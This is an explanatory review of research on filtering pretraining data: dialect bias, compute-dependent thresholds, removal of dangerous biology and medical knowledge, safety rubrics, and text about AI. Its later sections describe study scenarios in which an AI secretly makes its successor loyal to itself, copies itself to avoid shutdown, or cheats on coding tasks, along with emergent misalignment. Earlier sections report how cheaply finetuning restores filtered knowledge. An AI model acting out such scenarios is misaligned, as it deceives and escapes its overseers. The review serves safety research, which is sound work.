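The dialect bias found in toxicity classifiers also appears in quality filters. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 pretraining corpora for African American Language, their term for African-American English. They found it in about 0.03% of documents in a sample of FineWeb but only 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, the lowest share of any corpus.

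They then ran 16 filters on web documents that a dialect classifier had labelled as either African American Language or White Mainstream English. The filters included language detectors, a toxicity classifier and many quality classifiers, such as FineWeb-Edu's. Thirteen gave lower average scores to the African American Language documents. Two of the three exceptions were trained with Wikipedia as the example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains little of the dialect.

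The size of the bias is uncertain because the dialect classifier, which was trained on tweets, makes many mistakes on web pages. Three native speakers checked a sample of documents from C4 and found features of the dialect in only 23% of those to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a quality filter ought to remove. The comparison of filters used a different corpus and a cutoff of 80%, but that corpus probably contained similar junk, so some of the low scores may have been justified.

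Deas and colleagues also tested the 16 filters on cleaner text, transcripts of natural conversation. Eleven scored the transcripts above both hip hop lyrics and tweets, but this test had no mainstream English for comparison. They trained no models, but the perplexities in the table above give some evidence of how filtering affects them. Filtering made predictions of tweets worse in both dialects, and more so in African-American English.

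A developer who wants a model to understand speakers of African American Language would have to look for better sources as well as loosen the filters. Native speakers judged that about half of the C4 documents with features of the dialect were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were marketing posts by companies imitating the dialect.

### Why the best threshold depends on compute

The FineWeb developers chose their threshold by training models of 1.71 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens each, which takes about 3 × 10²⁰ operations per model. The German team compared thresholds using runs of almost the same size. Several later results suggest that larger runs need looser filters.

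*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* covers more than 500 models, trained with between 10¹⁹ and 10²² operations. At 10²⁰ operations, keeping the top 3% of the text worked best. Extrapolating the fitted trend beyond the largest run gives a best share of 30% at 10²³ operations. Reflection's developers found a similar shift among the models they trained. They divided their English web text by quality score into twenty tiers with equal numbers of tokens. Keeping the top three tiers was best for the smallest models, and the top six for the largest. Beam was to be much larger than any of these, so they guessed that the trend would continue and kept nine tiers, or 45% of the text.

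Nait Saada and colleagues also found that the best share varied with compute, but they saw no clear trend after allowing for noise. They suspect that extrapolation explains the difference from the earlier paper. That objection doesn't apply to Reflection's move from three tiers to six.

One reason for the shift is that strict filters leave too little text for a full training run. If a filter keeps the best 3% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 300 billion remain. A full run on 15 trillion tokens would have to go through these 50 times, and earlier work found that repetition brings diminishing returns after about four passes. Keeping the best 30% would reduce this to five passes. A test run on 30 billion tokens doesn't reveal this drawback of strict filtering, because it uses only a tenth of the filtered text and repeats no documents. Reflection's developers correct for this by shrinking the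 dataset along with the model, so that a small run repeats documents as often as the final one will.

The best share also grew in experiments that never repeated text, so repetition isn't the whole explanation. Larger models seem to learn better from poor documents. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) suggest in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that a large network can handle bad text with components that don't interfere with the rest, while a small one lacks the capacity to keep them separate. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model.

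They also trained models of various sizes on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. At 15 million parameters, the smallest size, four of the filtered versions stayed ahead of the raw sample however long training went on. At 330 million or more, the raw sample eventually beat all five, even at predicting text from FineWeb-Edu.

The experiment was deliberately short of data. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which the models had to repeat many times. For a full 240-trillion-token crawl, Mohri and colleagues estimate that dropping a standard set of filters would help only at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. Until training runs reach that size, developers still benefit from some filtering, but a threshold that looks best in a small run is likely to be too strict for a large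 one.

### Can a quality score stand in for a safety score?

Educational quality scores seem to be a poor substitute for a toxicity filter, although textbooks do contain less abuse than forums. The quality filter that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested left most of the toxic text in place, and the FineWeb-Edu results show no sign that its classifier singles out harmful text. The FineWeb developers tested their models on nine collections from the "manosphere", a group of online communities known for hostility to women. Filtering raised perplexity on these collections by 14 to 32%, about the same as on Reddit in general and far less than on tweets in African-American English. The model had learned less about casual writing of every kind, whether or not it was harmful.

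Clear writing about a dangerous subject is harder to handle, because the rubric gives points for the same qualities that make instructions useful. Some dangerous technical text will score low because it is too advanced for schoolchildren, but this protection is accidental and disappears if a developer rewrites the rubric to admit more science. Reflection's developers included well-written documents on taboo subjects in their hand-picked test set because they think quality classifiers can misjudge such documents.

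A quality score would be a poor safety filter even if it tracked harm fairly well, because the two purposes call for different thresholds. As training runs grow, developers have good reason to keep more low-scored text. With a single score, they would readmit harmful documents along with mediocre ones, even though a larger compute budget doesn't make the harmful ones safer to train on. With a separate safety score, they can loosen the quality filter without loosening the safety filter.

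## Filters for dangerous knowledge

A filter for dangerous knowledge removes training text based on its subject, so that the model never learns the facts it would need to help someone build a weapon. Such filters matter most to developers who publish their models' weights, because users can then finetune the models to stop refusing.

Researchers mostly test these filters on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological threats. Others try to remove medical knowledge, because even small models learn enough medicine for a drop in that knowledge to be detectable.

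### A word list and a small classifier

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which Llama 3.3 70B extracted from about 15,000 papers that experts had selected as relevant. Any document with at least two of these terms goes to ModernBERT-Large, a small text classifier, and the filter removes the document if any part of it scores above a threshold. Only 8.42% of pretraining documents reached the classifier, which helped keep the whole process to 0.83% of the training compute.

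The experts had labelled almost only scientific papers, and a classifier trained on those labels alone might have missed the same facts in a lecture or a news story. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added web pages that Llama had labelled. They also set a low threshold, 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, because they would rather lose harmless text than miss relevant text.

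The models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and instructions, a stage called annealing. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document the word list catches, which is 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in annealing. The weak filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier in annealing, where it removes 4.96%. The training data for the two filtered models therefore differs only in annealing, the last eleventh of training. An appendix adds a model whose data was filtered with the classifier in both stages.

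The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The multiple-choice column leaves out 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. For the next column, the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so the model couldn't compare them. Guessing gives 25% in both of these columns. The last column averages scores on four tests of general knowledge and language.

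| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| List (strong) | List | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| List (weak) | List and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

All three filters removed most of the targeted knowledge, with little difference between them. The classifier was useful mainly for returning harmless documents to the training set, since more than half of what the word list flags can be irrelevant. Even this benefit is uncertain, because much of the gain on general tests comes from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, and there was only one model per combination of filters. The experiment is strong evidence that removing the right text works, but weaker evidence for the value of a scoring model,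 because a word list did about as well.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by finetuning them on up to 305 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much finetuning as models protected after training. The main comparison was with *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Finetuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after the same finetuning.

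Filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous topics well when given a passage containing the answer, which is roughly the situation of a model with a search tool. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two withstood finetuning and such a passage together.

### The best classifier did not make the best filter

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, which compared several scorers on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The scorer that needed the least compute measured how densely a document mentions names from a list. Others included fastText and a small language model finetuned on labelled examples, as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted with written rules. Another method compared the prediction errors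 of two versions of a model, one specialized in harmful text. If the specialized version predicts a document much better than the ordinary one, the document is probably harmful.

The researchers had no labelled documents, so they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some by answering harmless and harmful science questions. The prompted Sonnet reached the highest F1 score on these documents, 0.96, and the small finetuned model came second with 0.94. Running Sonnet on a whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they scored the corpus with the small model. They then tested whether adding Sonnet as a second step, or using the list of names alongside the small model, would improve the filter.

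The small model alone was the best choice. The list of names brought no consistent benefit. With Sonnet as a second step, the filter failed, and the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that their synthetic test documents were too unlike real pretraining text. The result shows that a difference of 0.02 in F1 on those documents did not predict which filter would work, but it doesn't prove that the small model was the better classifier, because Sonnet never filtered a corpus by itself.

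With the chosen filter, accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Other abilities did not drop significantly. The filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of documents, so a smaller dataset can't explain the change. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether finetuning would restore the lost accuracy.

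### Removing tokens instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, aiming to remove a model's knowledge of medicine but keep its knowledge of biology. When they ran a document classifier over FineWeb-Edu, only half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical, so removing those documents would also waste a lot of non-medical text. Many of the documents the classifier passed contained a few medical sentences, which a token filter can remove while keeping the rest of the page.

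They did this in two ways. With *masking*, the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. With *removal*, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

The classifier needs a label for each token, and the right label depends on context, since a word such as "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford took their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which match recognizable topics. They used one built for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and had Claude models describe its features and pick out the medical ones, of which there were about 600. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that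 it would cover whole phrases.

A probe trained on 8.2 million labelled tokens scored the entire corpus. Its inputs are the activations of two small language models, one processing the text forwards and the other backwards, so it has the context on both sides of each token. The final version, based on 224-million-parameter models, reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web pages, compared with 0.81 for a probe on the larger, general-purpose ModernBERT-Large.

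Rathi and Radford found that more accurate classifiers made better filters when each removed 20% of the tokens. Anthropic found the opposite, perhaps because it tested its classifiers on synthetic answers, while Rathi and Radford used pages from the same source as the pretraining text.

In one experiment, flipping some of the classifier's decisions at random made the filter much less effective, even when the error rate rose only slightly. A developer with a poor classifier can partly make up for its errors by lowering the threshold so that the filter removes more text. An aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text and most of the rest, but a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. However, the more tokens the filter removed, the worse the models became at everything.

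Training on coarser labels, with each token inheriting the label of its sentence or document, made the filters only slightly worse. A token classifier trained on labels from a much weaker 13-million-parameter model was more accurate than that model, but a document classifier trained the same way was less accurate than the model that labeled its data.

Filtering also has to start early. Waiting until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

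### How the effect grows with the target

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the filter's effect as a *compute slowdown*. Suppose a model trained on filtered data with compute C reaches a certain prediction error on medical text, and one trained on unfiltered data would need only compute C_b to reach the same error. The slowdown is C / C_b.

In both series, error falls roughly as a power of compute. If it is aC^(−α) without the filter and bC^(−β) with it, setting the two errors equal gives

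C / C_b = (b/a)^(1/α) · C^(1 − β/α).

The filtered models improved more slowly on medical text, so β is smaller than α and the slowdown grows with compute. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal.

Training compute in this series grows with the square of the number of parameters, so these figures can be converted to model sizes. By that rule, the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters (1.8 billion divided by √30), and the token-filtered one about as well as an unfiltered model of 22 million. That is smaller than any model in the series, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the trend line downwards. Other tests still clearly show that filtering reduced medical knowledge, since the filtered models scored near chance on two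 medical exams, while losing only a little biology knowledge.

*DETER* measured the effect of the same kinds of filter in different units. In the table, the rise in error is how much worse a filtered model predicted the correct answers to medical questions than an unfiltered model did. The last two columns show how much finetuning on medical papers it took for the filtered model to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered one.

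| Target parameters | Rise in error, document filter | Rise in error, token filter | Tokens to undo document filter | Tokens to undo token filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 | 130,000 | 160,000 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 | 120,000 | 180,000 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 | 120,000 | 180,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 3.04 | 100,000 | 230,000 |

By these measures, the effect of document filtering didn't grow. The effect of token filtering did, although the largest model's filter also removed more text (20% of tokens instead of 15%). The two papers can both be right about document filters, because each further reduction in error takes more compute than the last, so a constant gap in error can correspond to a growing slowdown. The error or the exam score is the better guide to how much of the filtered knowledge a larger model will lack. The slowdown is more useful for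 judging how far the model has fallen behind an unfiltered one.

Finetuning undid the effect of these filters with a tiny fraction of the 305 million tokens used against the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The models and filters differ, and so do the tests. A model can learn to predict medical papers partly by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, while WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of particular facts.

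*DETER* also uses the highest-scored documents. During pretraining, its method occasionally takes a training step in the wrong direction on some of the documents the filter removed, which makes the model worse at predicting them. At a billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with document filtering alone. In the smallest model, the attacker needed only about three times as many.

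*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest series of filtered language models. As model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the rest. The paper also tests a method that stores each sensitive subject in a separate part of the network, which the developer can switch off. When only some of the sensitive text had labels, this method removed far more of the unwanted ability than filtering did. With filtering, any sensitive text the scoring model misses goes into training as usual.

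Mohri and colleagues found that quality filters, by contrast, lose their advantage with more compute. Both trends may have the same cause. A larger model learns more from almost any text, so it loses more when developers discard mediocre or medical pages. Developers intend that loss when they filter out medical pages.

### Protein models and an 80-dollar repair

All of these filters mislabel some data, which makes it hard to tell how well a perfect filter would work. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), which the UK AI Security Institute published in October, came closer to testing this. The researchers removed viral proteins, which they identified using a database of the organism each protein comes from rather than a scoring model. Their widest filter also removed close relatives of those proteins.

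A protein language model treats a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learns to fill in hidden letters. Developers often publish the weights of such models, and some leave viral data out of the training set as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, all on the same number of tokens.

Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the loss grew with each increase in model size. Performance on other proteins barely changed. The researchers also had the models rank mutations by their effect and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model size to the largest, the rank correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it.

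Results varied widely around the average. One family of viruses accounted for more than three quarters of the decline in the largest model's ability to fill in hidden letters. Unfiltered models predicted this family best, so there was more ability for the filter to remove. Each model was trained only once, so small differences between model sizes may be due to chance, but the overall pattern appeared in all three kinds of test.

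Finetuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. The compute needed rose from less than half an exaFLOP (10¹⁸ operations) at 150 million parameters to between 14 and 24 at 3 billion. That is still only 12 to 20 hours on one H100 GPU, which costs 47 to 79 dollars. Larger models learned faster during finetuning but had more performance to recover, so they needed more tokens as well as more compute per token.

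Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a finetuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* costs about 50 dollars, so computing is no real obstacle for an attacker. Getting the data may be. Although most of the relevant protein sequences are public, the WMDP questions and documents reportedly cost over 200,000 dollars to produce, and good training text on truly dangerous subjects should be harder still to assemble. A filter for an open model therefore protects most when the removed text is hard for an attacker to find.

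### Why a topic may transfer better than a disposition

Filtering out dangerous knowledge has worked more reliably than filtering out toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because facts are precise and come from a small share of the training documents, while a disposition, such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests, requires no precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

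I think this is also a reason to expect topic filters to transfer across model sizes. If the documents that report an experimental result are missing, a larger model usually can't learn the result from unrelated text such as cookery pages, even though it learns better from them. But it can learn what cruelty looks like from novels, court reports and history books, and a filter that removed all of those would leave very little training data.

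Scoring text for dangerous knowledge is also easier than scoring it for its effect on a model's dispositions. A small model can judge whether a page is about medicine on behalf of a large one, because the answer is the same whichever model trains on the page. But the behaviour a model learns from a set of conversations depends on the model, so even a perfect description of the text may not predict its effect on a larger target. For example, the insecure code that made GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 broadly malicious had almost no such effect on weaker models.

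Rathi and Radford found that, after the same refusal training, models trained with medical tokens removed declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more ordinary ones. They explain this by saying that the model only has to tell unfamiliar text from familiar text. Filtering toxic text, by contrast, makes models worse at recognizing toxicity. Abusive language doesn't stand out in the same way because it is made of words that the model has also seen in harmless settings. The medical result didn't hold for document filtering, which produced models that refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

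None of these experiments removed both a topic and a disposition from the same series of models, so the comparison is indirect. Some text is also hard to classify as one or the other. For example, how AI systems behave is a topic, but writing about it may also shape a model's disposition.

Topic filters may not keep working on much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse because a model that learns from fewer examples may pick up a subject from the documents that a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether larger models will need more extensive filtering and whether they could learn dangerous abilities from harmless text.

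The protein study gives some evidence that harmless data can restore part of an ability that filtering removed. When Maiwald and colleagues finetuned the largest filtered model, which has 3 billion parameters, on measurements of non-viral proteins only, its rank correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That was still 0.091 below an unfiltered model with the same finetuning. The filtered model can't recover the rest of the ability through reasoning.

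## Scoring pretraining text for safety and for its portrayal of AI

A filter for dangerous knowledge works by keeping the model from learning it. This is less useful when the aim is to give a model good values, because people will ask it to help with cruel or dishonest plans whether or not its training data described any. Researchers who score text for values have therefore looked for alternatives to deleting the text that scores badly. Some label or rewrite that text, and others add better text to outweigh it.

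### Labelling bad text instead of removing it

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. To reduce toxicity, they scored each sentence with Detoxify, a classifier of about the same size as the models, trained on Jigsaw's collection of comments. They then put a good or bad marker in front of each sentence based on its score, and the model learned to predict the markers along with the text. When they used the finished model, they supplied the good marker first, and the model continued with the kind of sentence that had followed that marker in training.

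Without labels, a model learns a mixture of good and bad sentences,

p(x) = p(good) · p(x | good) + p(bad) · p(x | bad),

where x is a sentence. Filtering removes the second term, along with whatever the model could have learned from the bad text about grammar or facts. With labels, the model learns both conditional distributions with the same parameters, and a user can then sample from p(x | good) alone.

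Labelling cut the average toxicity of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on Detoxify's scale from 0 to 1. The labelled model was also slightly better than an ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, while the filtered model was worse. Korbak and colleagues ran similar experiments on personal information and badly formatted code. In all three experiments, filtering was the best or second-best method for reducing unwanted output, but in the personal information and code experiments it reduced general ability more than any other method. Labelling reduced unwanted output more when it started early. In the personal information experiment, the score for unwanted output was 0.0013 with labels from the beginning of training and 0.0018 with labels only in the second half.

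As in the experiments with Perspective, the classifier that judged the training text also scored the output. This is a bigger worry with labels than with filtering, because the target model learns from the labels to imitate the classifier's judgements, including its mistakes. The protection was also incomplete. When another language model searched for prompts that would draw out toxic replies, the replies kept getting worse over ten rounds.

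### A safety rubric for web pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined labelling with rewriting. Their target model had 1.7 billion parameters, and their corpus had 600 billion tokens. Their rubric runs from 0 (safe for everyone) to 5 (highly unsafe). A page gets the highest score that applies to any part of it, whereas the rubric for educational quality adds points together. Mild profanity scores 1, and unqualified financial advice or a passing mention of religious beliefs scores 2. Stereotypes and brief mentions of crime score 3, slurs and conspiracy theories score 4, and hate speech and instructions for illegal acts score 5.

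GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of pages with this rubric. Maini and colleagues then used two models to predict its ratings: a finetuned embedding model with 137 million parameters, and Qwen 2.5-7B prompted with the rubric. They gave each page the higher of the two scores because they would rather misjudge a safe page than miss an unsafe one. They ran the embedding model on at most 512 tokens at a time, so they split long pages into pieces and used the highest score.

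Of the held-out pages that GPT-4o-mini had rated 1 or higher, the small model caught 77%, Qwen 89%, and the two together 95%. A profanity checker that other developers had used to filter the Pile caught 3%, though it wasn't designed to find things like financial advice. The small model and Qwen together were poor at telling the six levels apart, with an average F1 score across levels of 0.36, compared with 0.41 for the small model alone. Other candidates were worse at recognizing harmless text. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about motorized sunglasses, citing self-harm and "potential radiation exposure".

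The scoring took a lot of compute. Running a 7-billion-parameter model over a corpus takes about 1.4 times as much compute as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on it (7 / (3 × 1.7)). This would matter much less if the target model were large.

Each page's treatment depended on its score. Pages that scored 0 stayed unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages with scores from 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or conversations that explain why the subject is sensitive. For example, it turned an archive's description of a lynching postcard into a conversation between a parent and a child about racism. Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and Llama then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. Maini and colleagues also trained on unsafe text with a warning marker scattered through it. When the trained model wrote an answer, a search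 procedure compared possible continuations and discarded the half most likely to lead to the marker.

The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests a model complies with. All the models first went through the same finetuning to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which brought the rate close to zero. Further finetuning on school mathematics undid much of this, and the table shows the rates afterwards. The last column is the average score on nine tests of general ability.

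| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Pages with a score of 0 only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | not reported |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| The same, plus markers and search | about 8% | not reported |

Keeping only the safest pages increased the model's compliance rate by 5 percentage points. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that toxicity filtering makes models worse at recognizing toxicity. The increase is small enough to be due to chance in one training run, but there is no sign here that strict filtering helped.

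The later rows are better evidence that the added text helped than that the scores did. The experiment did not test having Llama rewrite randomly chosen pages or write refusals from a plain list of harmful subjects. Either might have worked about as well, in which case an accurate classifier would have contributed little.

### When to introduce the rewritten text

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested timing using the same data and target model size. They added the rewritten pages and refusals to the mix at the start, after 20% of the 600 billion tokens, after 60%, or never. The models trained only on safe pages until then, or throughout if they never added them.

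Before finetuning and with ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the model trained only on safe pages was the least safe. With the search procedure that avoids the warning marker, starting at the beginning worked best. This may be because the model needs many examples to link the marker reliably to unsafe text. Probes of the models' activations support this explanation, since they separated safe from unsafe text best when the markers were present from the start.

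Models that were given the added text later also saw less of it, so timing and quantity changed together. Quantity alone can't explain the results, because more added text did not consistently make a model safer. But Sam and colleagues seem to have trained only one model per schedule, which is too few to establish that 20% is better than 0%. Their more useful result is a second case in which training only on safe text produced the least safe base model, although the team and data were largely the same as in the first case.

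### Text about AI systems

Pretraining data also contains a lot of writing about AI, much of it about machines that deceive people or seize power. Under the hypothesis of *self-fulfilling misalignment*, a model learns from this text to expect such behavior from AIs, and may behave that way itself once a developer tells it that it is an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this hypothesis with models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents.

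The researchers used a blocklist to find text about AI, a cruder method than a trained classifier. It flagged every document containing a term such as "OpenAI", "HAL 9000" or "large language model". It also flagged documents that contained both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "kills" or "manipulates", even if the two were far apart. The researchers adjusted the list until it caught all 230 examples of harmful machines or other non-human minds in a hand-labelled set while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The final list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text.

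Much of that text had little to do with misbehaving AI. Common triggers included "machine learning" and "transformers", and "transformers" presumably also catches pages about electrical equipment. One flagged document was a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course. The researchers replaced the flagged documents with repeats of others so that the filtered model trained on the same number of tokens, but they did not compare it with a model trained after removing a random 9.3% of the data.

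For two other models, they left the web text unfiltered and added synthetic documents, about 1% of all tokens, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI behaves badly in one set and well in the other. The documents include news articles, research papers and stories.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents describe situations like those in these questions. The other 1,503 come from a textbook and have no matching documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last column is for models that had also been finetuned as assistants, with an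 instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned AI | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned AI | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Filtered, plus aligned AI | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Filtering lowered the rate by 14 points on the article questions, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it by 36. With those documents added, filtering lowered the rate by only a few more points, and most of that further reduction disappeared after finetuning.

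The 51% figure is weak evidence that bad examples make a model worse, because choosing at random would give 50%. Better evidence comes from models given the misaligned documents only late in training. The rate was 67% when the documents appeared only in midtraining and 74% when they appeared only in an extra billion tokens at the end. Adding the aligned documents in that last billion tokens instead lowered the rate to 1%. A developer who can carefully score only part of the data should probably begin with the text used last in training.

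### What survived further training

The benefit of the aligned documents lasted through finetuning on more than two million conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The model trained on those documents kept its rate of 9%, while the model trained on unfiltered data improved only to 34%. The safety examples in the finetuning data mostly concerned misuse and toxic requests rather than deception or power-seeking, so more relevant examples might have narrowed the gap.

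Surprisingly, the model trained on the misaligned documents throughout pretraining ended up better than the unfiltered one, at 21%. Li and colleagues similarly found that some toxic text makes a model easier to detoxify. But models trained on the misaligned documents only late in training stayed worse than the unfiltered one, at 42 to 43%. Whether it is right to score these documents as harmful therefore depends on when the model is trained on them and whether the developer measures the effect before or after finetuning.

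None of the pretraining mixtures protected against emergent misalignment. After finetuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all four main models gave broadly misaligned answers, including the one trained on the aligned documents.

The results also changed between versions of the study. A December 2025 draft of *Alignment Pretraining* reported rates of 41% for the unfiltered model, 61% with misaligned documents and 4% with aligned ones. Some of the difference comes from the design, since the draft's experiments added documents only in midtraining and combined the aligned ones with filtering. The draft also reported that finetuning on coding and quiz questions returned models to the rates they had before they were trained as assistants. That result disappeared in a larger rerun, and the researchers wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves".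 The final version still has only one training run per mixture, so the gap between 45% and 9% is much more reliable than the one between 45% and 51%.

### What a score for values would have to measure

Suppose a manual, a short story and an essay share a topic, an AI system that engineers plan to switch off. The manual explains the shutdown procedure. In the story, the system secretly copies itself to another computer, with terrible results. The essay argues that the system would be right to copy itself secretly. The story and the essay both *portray* an AI that resists control, but only the essay *endorses* its resistance.

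The blocklist mostly detects topic, though its negative words are a rough attempt to detect portrayal. Maini and colleagues' rubric mixes all three properties. A page that briefly mentions a crime gets 3 points even if it condemns the crime, while much of what gets 5 points is advocacy or instruction. A developer therefore can't tell from the score alone which property accounts for it.

The distinction matters because the most useful documents may look like the most harmful ones. In many of the synthetic documents that made models better, an AI considers deceiving its developers and then decides against it. These documents use so many blocklisted words that applying the blocklist to the synthetic text would have removed nearly all of them.

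Favourable portrayals of AI aren't enough either. The researchers also tried adding fiction with kind AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. These stories improved the test results far less than the documents about high-stakes decisions did. This may be because most of a novel's text is about plot and scenery, or because lessons from everyday kindness don't carry over to a decision about deceiving one's developers. The stories would still have scored highly on a measure of how positively a text depicts AI.

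There is less evidence about endorsement. *Safety Pretraining* comes closest to testing it, by comparing unfiltered pages with safe pages plus rewritten ones. The rewriting kept the sensitive topics but added disapproval, and attack success fell from 38.8% to 33.6%. The rewriting also turned the pages into lessons for schoolchildren, so the change in style may have contributed to the drop.

Even a score that separated all three properties and caught every harmful portrayal of AI would have limited use as a filter, because adding good text did more than removing bad text. The comparison is somewhat unfair to filtering, since the researchers designed the added documents around the test questions and their blocklist removed a lot of harmless text. But they also found that natural examples of well-behaved AI were rare, so a scoring model would have few to select. Scoring may be more useful for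 choosing which pages to rewrite, or for checking whether synthetic documents portray AI as intended.

### Other targets

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) comes closest to testing a more capable target. The researchers used three copies of a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained two of the copies on about 340 million tokens of the synthetic documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, one on documents about aligned AI and the other on documents about misaligned AI. The third copy received none of these documents. They then trained all three to reason through mathematics and coding problems, without any safety training.

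On the multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In conversations, the copy trained on aligned documents and the copy trained on misaligned documents behaved about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on misaligned documents did better. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, they did not differ significantly on average.

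OpenAI did not test filtering. It also changed the training recipe and the amount of added text along with the target model, so the weaker effect can't be attributed to model size. The result still casts doubt on the multiple-choice test as a measure of values. A model may learn which answer is expected of an AI in a safety scenario without behaving differently when it carries out tasks. A ranking of documents based on that test could therefore fail for a larger model even if the larger model gave the same answers as the small one.

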